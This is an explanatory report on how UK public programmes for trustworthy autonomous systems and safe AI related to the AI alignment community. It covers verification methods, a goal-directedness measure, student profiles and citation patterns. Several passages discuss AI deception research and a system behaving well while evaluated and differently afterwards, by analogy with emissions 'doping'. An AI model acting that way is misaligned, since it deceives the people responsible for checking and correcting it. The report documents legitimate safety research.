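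Serious damage, by contrast, would lead engineers to redesign the robot after a single case, so their only data is the time it has worked without such damage. They begin with a limited statement, such as that they are 50 per cent confident the damage rate is below 1 in 5,000 per hour. The method then considers every probability distribution that fits the statement and finds the lowest and highest estimates these distributions allow.

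The highest estimate falls as the robot works without an accident, but only to a limit. In the simplest version of the method, the quick formula levels off at the engineers' threshold divided by their confidence, which is 1 in 2,500 in this example. The guarantee therefore always depends partly on what the engineers believed at the beginning.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated mission with six chains. At the third chain, the robot had eight possible plans that included cleaning it. All eight were acceptable, so the robot chose the one that cleaned the most chains. The attempt failed, which made the estimates more pessimistic and ruled out one plan. A second attempt, under another plan, also failed and left five acceptable plans. The third attempt succeeded. By the time the robot reached the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that needed no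 cleaning.

The researchers also timed the calculations over ten runs and considered them fast enough for this mission. Model checking took nearly all the time. The robot had a yes-or-no choice for each of six chains, which gave it 64 plans to check at the first chain and 32 at the second. Each extra chain doubles the number, so a mission with 20 chains would begin with more than a million plans. Zhao and colleagues name this growth as a limitation, along with the expertise needed to build the model and the difficulty of choosing even rough initial beliefs. The demonstration is better evidence for the method's logic than for its performance at sea, where the model's structure might also be wrong.

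### Work from the other four nodes

The Security node, TAS-S, worked on proofs as well as on attacks. One of its results concerns the arithmetic needed to prove things about moving machines. Suppose the hospital robot is braking towards a wall. Let v be its speed, d its distance from the wall and a its deceleration. The engineers want to show that

v² ≤ 2ad

remains true throughout. While the robot brakes, both sides shrink at the same rate, 2av, so if the statement holds when braking starts, it continues to hold. The robot cannot go through the wall, because d would then be negative and v² cannot be. At 1.5 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot must start braking at least 1.125 metres from the wall. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, it needs 2.25 metres.

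Checking such a proof by computer requires reasoning about real numbers, not just whole ones. Amazon, Intel and Microsoft use a specification language called TLA+, but its proof software could automatically prove statements only about whole numbers. According to TAS-S's *Final Report* (2024), researchers at Lancaster extended the software to real numbers by passing statements about them to an existing solver. The software still does not support exponentiation, although v² can be written as v × v. The work gives engineers a tool for proving safety but does not prove that any particular vehicle is safe.

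The node also developed software that infers what an unknown drone intends to do from how it moves. The node reports a 48.28 per cent improvement over traditional methods, but that figure is hard to judge without the original scores, since it could describe a rise from 20 to 30 per cent accuracy or from 60 to 89. Another part of the node studied public attitudes and found that trust in autonomous systems was correlated with trust in regulators and manufacturers and with personal experience. Nurses might, for example, distrust a well-verified hospital robot because they distrust its manufacturer.

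The Trust, Functionality and Governance nodes made their clearest contributions to the specification problem in the roadmap, through arguments rather than experimental results. On trust, Abeywickrama and colleagues concluded that a machine that adapts to one person must keep adapting, because people change. Their example is a powered mobility device for a disabled child, whose skills develop over time.

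Suppose the child needs help on 40 per cent of the first 500 turns and 10 per cent of the next 500. A device that weighted all its data equally would estimate 25 per cent and would still be steering far too often. If it used only the last 50 turns, its estimate would reflect the improvement, but it would also fluctuate, because the number of those turns needing help could vary by chance from about one to nine. A specification would have to set the balance between responding too slowly and responding to noise.

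The argument from functionality concerns certification. Abeywickrama and colleagues list six standards and regulatory documents for aircraft and drones, and conclude that none of them covers the machine learning systems then under development for autonomous flight in uncertain conditions. Existing standards assume that engineers fix the requirements, build the aircraft, test it and then put it into service. If a drone later learns a new way to land in gusty wind, it no longer behaves as it did when it was certified. The roadmap calls for certification that continues during operation but does not specify who would check each change or how much change would require a new check.

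Under governance, the roadmap warns that a requirement may fail to capture its purpose. Developers often specify a medical program by requiring its output to agree with expert radiologists. Some programs for detecting COVID-19 in medical images achieved high accuracy by using irrelevant features instead of signs of the disease. Such a program could match the experts on 95 per cent of test images, as required, and then fail at another hospital. Abeywickrama and colleagues also claim that most system failures begin with mistakes by the people and organisations around the machine, and that regulators should therefore start by mapping who is responsible for what. They give no figures for the claim about failures, but it is consistent with the case of the robot that kept fetching ingredients, in which the error lay in the engineers' priorities.

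### How far verification had come by 2026

By 2026, researchers could take rules from a group of non-engineers, check them for conflicts, verify a model of a robot against them and generate code from the verified model. Calinescu and colleagues describe tools for each step. But in the model, "person on the floor" is simply an event, whereas a real robot relies on perception software to detect it.

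If the software misses 2 per cent of falls, the robot will not call for help after those falls, even though its model satisfies the rule. Engineers could make the detector more sensitive, but that could cause more false alarms. If it checked the room once a second and gave a false alarm on one check in 10,000, it would report about nine falls a day that never happened. A person who had to refuse help that often would probably switch the robot off.

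For the learned parts of a robot, Calinescu and colleagues propose training the system on labelled examples of situations that comply with the rules and situations that break them, and installing guardrails that block forbidden actions while the robot works. The system may learn a useful distinction from the examples, but this does not guarantee that it will apply the distinction correctly in a new situation. The guardrails resemble the shield described earlier and depend on the sensors in the same way. Both measures are mostly ways to work around the difficulty of proving properties of large neural networks, for which proofs still tend to cover only small changes to particular inputs.

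Learning during use makes the problem harder because retraining can change a network's behaviour on inputs that nobody meant to affect. The drone's engineers therefore could not assume that their 3,000 flights still counted. The rules may also change, because users differ in how soon they want help and developers cannot know this in advance. Calinescu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to let a system adapt to new rules while preserving the guarantees that engineers have already established. They also point out that a person's consent may last for days or weeks while a robot makes decisions several times a second, so somebody must decide how often the robot should ask again.

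Engineers in other fields have settled for a more limited goal. *From Biological Mechanisms to Task-Oriented Design Principles*, a review of fish-like robots, recommends defining a "verified envelope", the range of conditions in which a robot has been shown to work, and showing what happens at its edge. For a learned controller, this includes tests with missing sensor readings, delayed motors and a body stiffer or softer than usual. The review also recommends that developers report how often a safety filter steps in, to distinguish a backup that overrides one action in 10,000 from a filter that does much of the controller's job by overriding every third action.

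An envelope is easiest to define for a machine with one job in a known place, such as a tank, a hospital corridor or six underwater chains, where engineers can list and measure the conditions. Calinescu and colleagues want to apply their process to AI agents in general, including chatbots that give medical advice, but their worked example is a robot with a short list of events and actions. For a chatbot, somebody would first have to define which of all the things a person might type count as an event such as "the user is in danger".

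Calinescu and colleagues also allow for the possibility that no acceptable system exists. If the people consulted cannot agree on the rules, or the robot would need an ability that nobody can build, the developers should cancel the project, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a positive outcome. UKRI set up the programme largely to help bring autonomous systems into use, but a hospital that followed this advice might decide not to buy the robot.

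## People and problems the two communities shared

The two communities overlapped most among PhD students, especially at the STAI centre in London. Some of its students had worked at alignment organisations, and some wrote papers with alignment researchers while on UKRI grants. Professors and advisers had fewer and mostly looser ties.

### Students at the Safe and Trusted AI centre

Francis Rhys Ward, who joined the centre in 2020, also spent a summer as a research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Francis Rhys Ward*. That organisation studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on a vast scale. During his fellowship, Ward studied the incentives that AI agents may have to manipulate people and one another. By 2024 he had written related papers on deception by AI and on what it means for an AI agent to intend something. His co-authors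 on both included Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli, who had each helped to run the centre, and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind. Everitt was the lead author of the 2018 survey of AGI safety and had helped to build DeepMind's simulated test worlds.

Matt MacDermott joined the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI in 2021. In the centre's profile of him, *Matt MacDermott*, he describes a general interest in AI alignment, or how to create agents that act in accordance with human values, "even if those values are somewhat messy". One of his two reasons for joining was that people there worked on the subfield he cared about. Imperial College London lists him as a member of the Causal Incentives Working Group, in which researchers from DeepMind and several universities use causal models to study AI systems' incentives.

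Henrik Åslund, from the first intake of the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, had been a visiting researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was heavily involved in effective altruism, according to the centre's *Henrik Aslund*. His PhD was on safe exploration, the problem of letting a learning system try new actions without doing damage. He used verification techniques to tell safe strategies from unsafe ones, and hoped eventually to apply the work to side effects such as knocking over a drip stand. He had applied for his PhD before UKRI announced the centre, and joined at his supervisor's suggestion. The centre was therefore not the source of his interest in safety, though it did give him colleagues who shared it.

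A fourth student, profiled by the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, left a job in machine translation because the student thought AI had a good chance of transforming society within decades and wanted a career reducing the risks. The student's project is on how incentives make agents cooperate. Many alignment researchers would give the same reason for their choice of career, but no alignment group appears in the profile, so this is weaker evidence than the other three cases.

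### How many students worked on alignment

The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2023) reported 20 new students that autumn, up from the 14 it announced in 2022 and the 11 it announced in 2020. It also lists 11 students for 2019 and ten for 2021. If those two lists are complete, the five intakes brought in 66 students, almost exactly the number King's College London had planned.

The 28 profiles counted cover about two-fifths of the students, including the 21 from 2019 and 2021 and seven from 2023. Two of the 28 students (7 per cent) give value alignment as the subject of their PhD. Another three mention alignment as a wider interest, as a long-term aim or in describing what they want a product to do, bringing the total to 18 per cent.

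| Student | Joined | PhD topic | Connection with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazon Szabo | 2019 | How agents can reason about values in systems where norms control behaviour | Subject of the PhD |
| Alex Jackson | 2019 | How to respect human values when people are inconsistent | Subject of the PhD |
| Henrik Åslund | 2019 | Safe exploration | Long-term aim |
| Matt MacDermott | 2021 | Safe reinforcement learning | Wider interest |
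| Luke Thorburn | 2021 | Recommender and moderation systems that serve society's interests | What the product should do |

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI shows only the first few lines of each profile in its lists, so the count would miss a student who mentioned alignment further down.

Students who chose alignment as a topic were not always the ones who knew alignment researchers. Szabo came to the topic of value alignment through an undergraduate project in machine ethics, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Jazon Szabo*, and presented his work at conferences on multi-agent systems. Thorburn studied an existing technology, but he wrote a blog about it with Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment group at Berkeley. Ward was in the 2020 intake, so he falls outside the 28, but his description of his PhD would not have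 counted anyway, because it was about interactions between people and artificial agents and did not use the word "alignment". Imperial College London's *Current members* lists MacDermott's project as "Model checking agents that learn", which sounds like ordinary verification.

A keyword search would also wrongly include some PhD students, because the centre uses "aligned" for any student it has affiliated from outside its yearly intakes, whatever they study.

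The most recent students at the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI describe their work in different terms from earlier students. Of eight students the centre lists together, Nathalie Kirch and Israel Mason-Williams work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a neural network has learned, and Christos Ziakas names AI safety as an interest. None of the eight summaries mentions alignment, although alignment researchers often use mechanistic interpretability.

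### Measuring whether a system pursues a goal

The worry about the off switch applies only to a robot that pursues a goal. A delivery robot that merely repeats a recorded route has no reason to keep people away from its off switch. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure how well a goal accounts for a system's behaviour. They did so because goal-directed behaviour is critical to many concerns about harm from AI, including catastrophic harm.

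The measure builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. It therefore compares two predictions. One assumes that the system pursues a particular goal, with more or less skill, and the other assumes that it acts at random.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a mouse. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. They draw this as a network of three variables (the cheese's position, the mouse's movement and the outcome), with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its direct causes.

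A researcher turns the network into a *causal influence diagram* by labelling the movement as a decision and adding a utility, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The utility is a hypothesis about the mouse, so the researcher doesn't have to find it in the mouse's brain.

The next step is to work out how a mouse with that goal would behave. A clumsy mouse may want the cheese as much as a skilful one, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility the mouse could achieve. For each, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. With a single decision, these behaviours all have the form

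π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s)),

where U(d, s) is the average utility of action d in situation s, the sum runs over all available actions d′, and β stands for skill. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random. As β grows it nearly always chooses the best action, and with a large negative β it nearly always chooses the worst.

The system's *maximum entropy goal-directedness* is its score under the value of β that predicts it best. If the system has k possible actions and actually behaves according to π, the score is

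MEG = max over β of E_π [ log₂ π_β(d | s) − log₂ (1/k) ],

where E_π is the average over what the system really does. If there are several decisions, the bracket contains one such difference for each.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability p, and a model with some value of β gives that move probability q. With two actions, log₂ (1/2) is −1, so the score to maximise is

p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q) + 1.

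It is highest when q = p. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, that gives 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1, or about 0.28 bits. Other mice score as follows:

| The mouse | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 1 bit |
| Goes towards it 80 per cent of the time | 0.28 bits |
| Chooses at random | 0 bits |
| Always goes left | 0 bits |
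| Always goes away from the cheese | 1 bit |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn 1 bit into 0.69 and 0.28 bits into 0.19.

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero because the cheese doesn't help predict where it goes. The mouse that always runs away gets the maximum score because it is very unlikely to fail so consistently by accident. Similarly, a hospital robot that always hit patients would get the same score for the goal of avoiding them as one that always avoided them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a minus sign to any system that does worse than chance, but they leave this out of the basic measure.

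The paper proves that doubling every utility or adding a constant to all of them does not change the score. This improves on putting the utilities directly into an existing method for inferring goals, which would have made the same mouse appear more goal-directed after the doubling. The paper also proves that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect.

Researchers often don't know what goal a system might have. They may suspect, for example, that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. A program can then search a large family of possible goals and report the highest score it finds. A theorem also limits how far ahead researchers have to look. If the hospital robot can affect next week's deliveries only through the state of the hospital tomorrow, its score for the best-fitting goal about tomorrow is at least as high as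 its score for any goal about next week.

### What the goal-directedness tests found

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a laptop in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four by ten squares. An agent starts in one top corner and tries to reach the other. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and with probability 0.3 the wind blows the agent one square closer to the cliff than its chosen move would. The agent gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

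In the first test, they made the agent worse by replacing a growing share of its choices with random ones:

| Random choices | Score for the true reward | Score for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fell almost to zero, as they should. But even the most competent agent in this test scored far higher for a goal the program had generated than for the reward the agent was following. The measure can therefore indicate that a system behaves as if it had a goal without identifying the goal.

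In the second test, the agents played perfectly. As the target grew from one square to four, the score for the true reward dropped from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the general decline to success at an easier task being weaker evidence that an agent is trying. When the program searched for a goal, the score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted this behaviour well.

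With a target of one square, however, the search averaged 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. A perfect search would have found the true reward, or something close to it, and matched that score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their program may miss the best goal, so the score it finds is a minimum.

Using the measure on a powerful system presents more serious obstacles. Researchers have to be able to run different behaviours in the system's environment, and the calculation may be impractical for anything much larger than a grid. They also have to decide which outcomes to examine. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would tell researchers little. If they overlook the outcome the system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly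 low.

The measure also applies only to the conditions in which researchers observed the system. In the hospital where every ward has a blue door, a robot whose goal is to reach wards and one whose goal is to reach blue doors behave identically, so they get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues think that deliberately changing the environment might distinguish true goals from accidental ones, but they leave this to future work.

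The study is about the strongest evidence of overlap that a single paper could provide. Two of its four researchers were at Imperial and one was at Google DeepMind, and it dealt with a central concern of alignment research. It acknowledges UKRI's grant to the STAI centre and another EPSRC grant, for safe reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence that the two communities shared methods. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI describes its focus as symbolic AI, but the measure uses probabilities and gradual numerical adjustment, and Everitt had already helped to develop causal influence diagrams for safety questions at DeepMind. MacDermott seems to have brought methods from alignment research into the centre more than the reverse.

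### Students at other publicly funded centres

James Fox, the fourth researcher on the study, thanks Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS), an EPSRC doctoral centre at Oxford that was not one of the sixteen AI centres. He also lists the London Initiative for Safe AI as an affiliation. His case is strong for the same reasons as MacDermott's, and it shows that publicly funded alignment work also took place outside centres with "safe" in their titles.

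The evidence for University College London's Foundational AI centre is much weaker. Rob Kirk of University College London organised a safety workshop with STAI students in 2022, but his being at the university is not enough to show that the centre trained or paid him.

Students at two other centres worked on alignment problems with no obvious tie to alignment groups. At Southampton's centre for nano-electronic devices and systems, Ilias Kazantzidis studied how to train agents from people's preferences and justifications, according to the University of Southampton's *Efficient agent training from Human Preferences and Justifications in safety-critical environments*. DeepMind's reward modelling plan uses the same basic idea.

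The University of Bristol's *Jack Hanslope* describes the student's research, which combines safe reinforcement learning with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out a reward from someone's behaviour. His working title was "Imitating Careful Experts to avoid Catastrophic Events". The hospital robot could use such a method to learn from porters who keep well clear of the drip stands, even if nobody has written a penalty for hitting one. "Catastrophic" here usually means a very costly failure at the task, such as a crash, rather than a threat to humanity. The work of Hanslope and Kazantzidis is therefore good evidence that the two communities shared problems, but it does little to show that they formed a single community.

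### Turing fellows and advisers

At least three of the 25 Turing AI Fellows had some connection with alignment research. One of them, Michael Wooldridge, wrote *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) with Fox, MacDermott and three others. The paper extends causal influence diagrams to groups of agents that may forget what they once knew or did. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI reported that it won a prize at a conference on reasoning about rationality and knowledge. The paper is evidence that Wooldridge worked with people from the alignment community, but he won his fellowship for simulations of markets and supply chains, not for alignment research.

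Yarin Gal's connection is less direct. Sebastian Farquhar, lead author of the semantic entropy study from Gal's group, also wrote *Discovering Agents* (2023) with MacDermott, Everitt and three others. *Discovering Agents* defined an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when the workings of its environment change. MacDermott and colleagues later built their measure partly to fix a weakness in this definition, which was that the same mouse could be classified as an agent or not depending on whether the modeller had drawn certain variables explicitly. Farquhar's work on both papers shows that members of Gal's group and DeepMind's safety researchers knew and used each other's ideas, but it is little evidence of Gal's own aims.

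The third fellow, Adrian Weller, had a formal but loose tie through his post at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Danit Gal, the TAS verifiability node's outside contact, had the same kind of tie as an associate fellow there. Her tie is weaker still because an adviser may do no more than attend a few meetings.

The STAI centre had an independent advisory board of nine. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *People* describes them mostly by employer. The employers named include four universities, the government's business department, the US Naval Research Laboratory and the Alan Turing Institute, but no alignment organisation. The centre's close ties to alignment research seem to have come through its students and their supervisors rather than through the board.

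### Workshops

Students also organised the centre's most visible meetings on safety. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022* (2022) lists Kirk and five STAI students, including Ward, MacDermott and Åslund, as the organisers of an event that November. They accepted 39 posters, and the event brought together PhD students from London universities and other early-career researchers. Half of the six organisers had a documented link to an alignment or existential risk group. Their stated aim, to make progress on guarantees that AI systems are safe and trustworthy, fitted verification research equally well.

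The following year, the centre's director, Elizabeth Black, and its co-director, Belardinelli, joined Ward and Åslund in organising a second workshop, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *2023 Workshop on Safe and Trustworthy AI (STAI 23)* (2023). It took place in July at a conference on logic programming, a branch of symbolic AI, and so presented safety research to people from that older tradition.

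Two international workshop series, SafeAI at the AAAI conference and AISafety at IJCAI, also brought together safety engineers and people worried about longer-term risk. Cambridge researchers on existential risk contributed their paper on safety-relevant characteristics to SafeAI in 2019. In 2021, Nandi Schoots of the STAI centre presented a paper at the AAAI workshop on the safety properties of inductive logic programming, a technique that learns explicit rules from examples. Many people assume that symbolic methods are safer, and the centre had built its programme on that assumption, so the topic suited a mixed audience. Two papers in one series are modest evidence of contact between the communities, because researchers can present at the same workshop without working together or reading each other's papers.

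### Shared funding and shared aims

UKRI funded the goal-directedness study but did not choose it. It gave King's and Imperial a grant to train students in safe and trusted AI, the centre admitted MacDermott, and he and his supervisor had room to decide what to work on. Ward also said that his supervisors gave him "the freedom to pursue my own technical interests". A grant acknowledgement therefore proves that public money supported alignment research, but not that the funder wanted that research in particular. The same freedom let other students with the same funding study fair division, bias in training data, or people's gaze when they work with machines.

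Even when the centre's students worked on the same topic, such as deception, their purposes could differ. Ward came to the topic from a group concerned with what advanced agents might do to people and to one another. A later student explains in the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Jack Contro* that he wants to detect deception and manipulation by AI systems so that governments and citizens can protect themselves. He worries that the algorithms will serve somebody's political or economic interests, so the deception may come from a company or campaign whose system is doing exactly what it was told to do.

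The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI advertised a project for 2024, *Deceptive AI & Society*, in which a student would study how machines and people deceive each other and when that might be permissible. The project treats some deception as good for society and aims to "reap the benefits" of it. A care robot that distracts a frightened patient with a harmless fib could be an example. For alignment researchers, the worrying case is a system that misleads the people responsible for correcting it. Contro's tools might also detect that system, if they work on a machine that is deceiving its own developers.

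## Where the two communities stayed apart, and why

PhD students moved fairly easily between the public programmes and alignment groups, but the TAS programme's calls for proposals and the papers its researchers cited show much less contact between the two communities.

### The wording of the calls

According to ResearchConnect, the TAS node call was for research in areas of "current un-met need" that would help bring autonomous systems into real-world use. Neither that summary nor ARPAS-UK's notice of the hub call mentions alignment or AGI. UKRI's more detailed responsibility call of February 2021 explained the programme's purpose and the criteria for judging bids, but did not mention alignment, general AI or catastrophic risk. The call referred to the "short and long-term benefit of society" but named no long-term danger.

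Some of UKRI's phrases come close to alignment researchers' concerns:

| Alignment concern | Nearest phrase in the responsibility call | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A system pursues the wrong objective | Systems should "function as expected for their purpose" | UKRI took the purpose as known |
| People cannot judge a very capable system's work | "meaningful and appropriate oversight" | UKRI did not discuss systems beyond people's ability to judge |
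| A system has side effects nobody wanted | "unexpected and/or undesirable results" | UKRI attributed these to busy, uncontrolled surroundings, not to a bad objective |
| A failure harms people on a vast scale | "very significant harmful and negative impact" | UKRI gave no scale and went on to public acceptance and deployment |

UKRI defined autonomous systems by their ability to sense, reason and adapt. That definition could have covered alignment research, such as work on how a trained agent comes to pursue an unintended goal.

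In September 2021 the government said in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. But the three programmes already had remits built around a shortage of skilled staff, support for leading researchers and the adoption of autonomous systems.

### What TAS researchers cited

The roadmap on specification by Abeywickrama and colleagues is the best single sample of what TAS researchers were reading, because its contributors came from across the programme. None of its 45 references is to the alignment literature. The list is fairly recent, with 31 references from 2017 or later, after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had appeared. It also extends beyond computing, with about half a dozen works on psychology and human behaviour.

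The significance of this absence depends on how much alignment research there was to cite. If 2 per cent of the papers relevant to the roadmap came from alignment researchers, and its contributors chose references without regard to community, the chance of finding no alignment papers among 45 references would be 0.98⁴⁵, or about 40 per cent. The chance would be about 10 per cent if the share were 5 per cent, and less than 1 per cent if it were 10 per cent. The reference list alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the contributors overlooked alignment research or had little of it to cite.

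The roadmap's subject matter is better evidence, because it includes problems that alignment researchers had addressed directly. The roadmap cites a 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification, which occurs when many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently in use, as with the robot that learned to go to blue doors instead of wards. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the paper to support their call for rigorous specifications, but an alignment researcher might have cited it as a reason to doubt that a correct specification is enough.

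TAS researchers discuss robots that must infer a person's skills, beliefs and intentions from sparse and noisy data, and call this "a particularly challenging inverse problem". Alignment researchers had written a great deal about inverse reinforcement learning, a problem of the same kind, but the two groups wanted the answer for different purposes. The TAS robot has to infer when a person wants help with a task its engineers have already chosen, while in alignment research the inferred wishes often become the machine's whole objective.

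The Verifiability node had a more direct link to alignment research. Mousavi and colleagues took their term "beneficiality" from a 2021 book chapter, *Trustworthy AI*. Its seven authors included Michael Fisher, a member of the node, and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The node's idea that people should ask what a system intends, as well as whether it works, therefore came partly from one of the best-known academics in alignment. However, Mousavi and colleagues' list of similar initiatives abroad includes programmes on trusted and assured autonomy and Stanford's centre for AI safety, but not Russell's centre.

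They also mention real machines that violated beneficiality by polluting more than the law allows. Mousavi had worked on detecting such "doping", which in a car means software that keeps emissions low during an official test and lets them rise on the road. One way to catch it is to compare two drives. With invented figures, the rule might be

|s₁ − s₂| ≤ 5 at every moment → |e₁ − e₂| ≤ 40,

where s is speed in kilometres per hour and e is emissions in milligrams per kilometre. A car that emits 80 milligrams in the test and 400 on an almost identical drive breaks the rule, and inspectors need not read its software to find out.

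Alignment researchers worry about a more general version, a system that behaves well while people are evaluating it and differently afterwards. Engineers have to build this behaviour into a car deliberately, but researchers fear that training could produce it in an AI system without anyone intending it. The same kind of comparison might help in both cases, but it requires a measure of how similar two situations are, which is much easier to define for two drives than for two conversations.

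### What counts of papers can show

The 2020 survey by Juric and colleagues counted papers by topic and did not examine citations or co-authorship. It is therefore poor evidence of how far apart the communities were, but its methods show why the question is hard to answer by counting.

The researchers adjusted their search terms in Scopus, a database of academic publications, until about 90 per cent of a sample of the results were relevant. They then used the same terms in Web of Science and Google Scholar. The 90 per cent threshold limits irrelevant results but not missed papers. A search that found 900 relevant papers and 100 irrelevant ones would meet it even if it had missed another 5,000 relevant papers.

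The literature search covered eleven areas, including value alignment, reward hacking and safe exploration. It left out verifiability, the subject of one TAS node, because the researchers couldn't find search terms that gave clean results. The papers found were mostly in conference proceedings (48 per cent) and journals (40 per cent). Among technical journals, *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most, with 249 articles, while the leading journals on AI ethics had 32 each.

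In the survey by Juric and colleagues, the most frequent keywords for tools and techniques were machine learning, with 3,052 uses, and classification, with 2,089. The eleven keywords they list include neither reinforcement learning, the setting for most problems on the alignment agenda, nor formal verification. The survey seems to have mainly covered a large literature on explaining and testing classifiers, which was not the main focus of either community.

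Alignment researchers' own surveys had a different limitation. They described the field team by team, which suits a charity or a company laboratory better than a TAS node, whose members were spread over several universities and often had other projects. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* has separate entries for teams as small as one of about two full-time researchers and another of four to six people. Reviews written for donors also went through the organisations one at a time and compared their output with their budgets. The Verifiability node's paper, by contrast, had 11 authors at six universities, and one of them, Ivan Tyukin, also held a Turing AI Fellowship.

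### Different machines

One explanation for the separation is that TAS researchers studied robots and vehicles, while alignment researchers were thinking about future general-purpose agents. The node call encouraged this impression. The University of Cambridge's staff notice *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019) gives the scope as artificial intelligence and "Autonomous Systems & Vehicles".

The programme's definition of an autonomous system included software as well as machines that move. The hub's director, Sarvapali Ramchurn, told the University of Southampton that a virus-tracing app would test people's trust just as a self-driving car would. Mousavi and colleagues included chatbots in the Verifiability node's plans.

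The range of tasks a machine had to perform did more to keep the communities apart than whether it had a body. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, most driverless vehicles that companies were considering for use depended on a careful description of their operating conditions, because without one nobody could specify the right behaviour. A motorway has lanes, speed limits and a short list of things that can happen, but no such list exists for an agent that can attempt any task on a computer, so engineers can't take the usual first step of describing the operating conditions.

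### Different time horizons

The communities also expected to need their results at different times. Mousavi and colleagues thought developers would probably start with one use, such as motorway driving, and add others as the technology matured and people came to trust it. If that is right, engineers can learn from each stage before they begin the next, so it makes sense to start with research on the present stage. Alignment researchers worried that a much more capable system might arrive before anyone knew how to control it, and that some of its failures might be irreversible.

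Concern about AGI explains alignment researchers' motives better than their experiments. By 2021 they were testing systems that already existed. TruthfulQA, a set of questions by researchers at Oxford and OpenAI, covers subjects on which many people hold false beliefs. Larger language models of the time tended to do worse on it because they had learned to imitate what people write, including their mistakes. A TAS researcher interested in medical chatbots could have used this result immediately, without having any opinion about AGI.

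### Writing rules or learning them

Both TAS and alignment researchers worked on what a system's specification should be. In TAS, the roadmap and the work on care robots were both largely about where specifications come from. The two communities differed over who or what should supply the specification. Most TAS researchers wanted people to write it down, with help from software, while many alignment researchers wanted a machine to learn it.

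The 2021 BASALT competition shows why the two communities stayed apart. Its organisers, who included alignment researchers from Berkeley and OpenAI, set tasks in the computer game Minecraft, such as building an attractive waterfall. People can easily tell which of two waterfalls looks better, but nobody has a formal definition of a good one, so the entrants had to build agents that learned from human feedback.

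Fisher and Louise Dennis, also of the Verifiability node, worked on the opposite kind of agent, one with explicit reasons for its decisions that engineers can examine. Engineers could find out why the hospital's delivery robot had entered a side corridor by looking up the goal it was pursuing. Researchers have to infer a goal from a trained network's behaviour, and Matt MacDermott's measure of goal-directedness addresses this problem.

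Learning and proof are compatible, however. Michael Cohen of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and his colleagues described a machine in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) that learns by imitating a person and comes with a mathematical limit on the harm it can do. Suppose the delivery robot is learning from a porter and has two plausible models of what the porter will do at a junction:

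| | Turn left | Turn right | Wait | Ask the porter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the porter | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Second model of the porter | 50% | 20% | 30% | – |
| What the robot does | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The robot takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. The three figures add up to 80 per cent, and in the remaining 20 per cent of cases the robot asks for help. As evidence rules out the wrong models, it asks for help less often.

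If the correct model gives the porter a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a drip stand, the robot's chance can't be higher as long as it still counts that model as plausible. This is because the robot always uses the lowest probability among its plausible models. The guarantee fails if the robot has discarded the correct model or never had it. A TAS verification researcher would have recognised this kind of result, a proof that holds under a stated assumption.

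That researcher might not have known that the paper came from alignment research. Cohen presented it to other alignment researchers as a response to the mesa-optimiser problem, but the word "mesa" does not appear in it. Peer reviewers may have prompted the omission, or the authors may have wanted a wider readership. A search for alignment researchers' terms would have missed this paper on one of their central problems.

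### Who could apply, and on what terms

Eligibility rules kept many alignment researchers from applying to lead a TAS project. According to the University of Cambridge, the leader of a node had to live in Britain and hold an academic post at lecturer level or above in an eligible organisation. DeepMind's safety team and independent researchers living on private grants could at best be partners. For the responsibility grants, UKRI also excluded people on postdoctoral fellowships, which are common in a young field.

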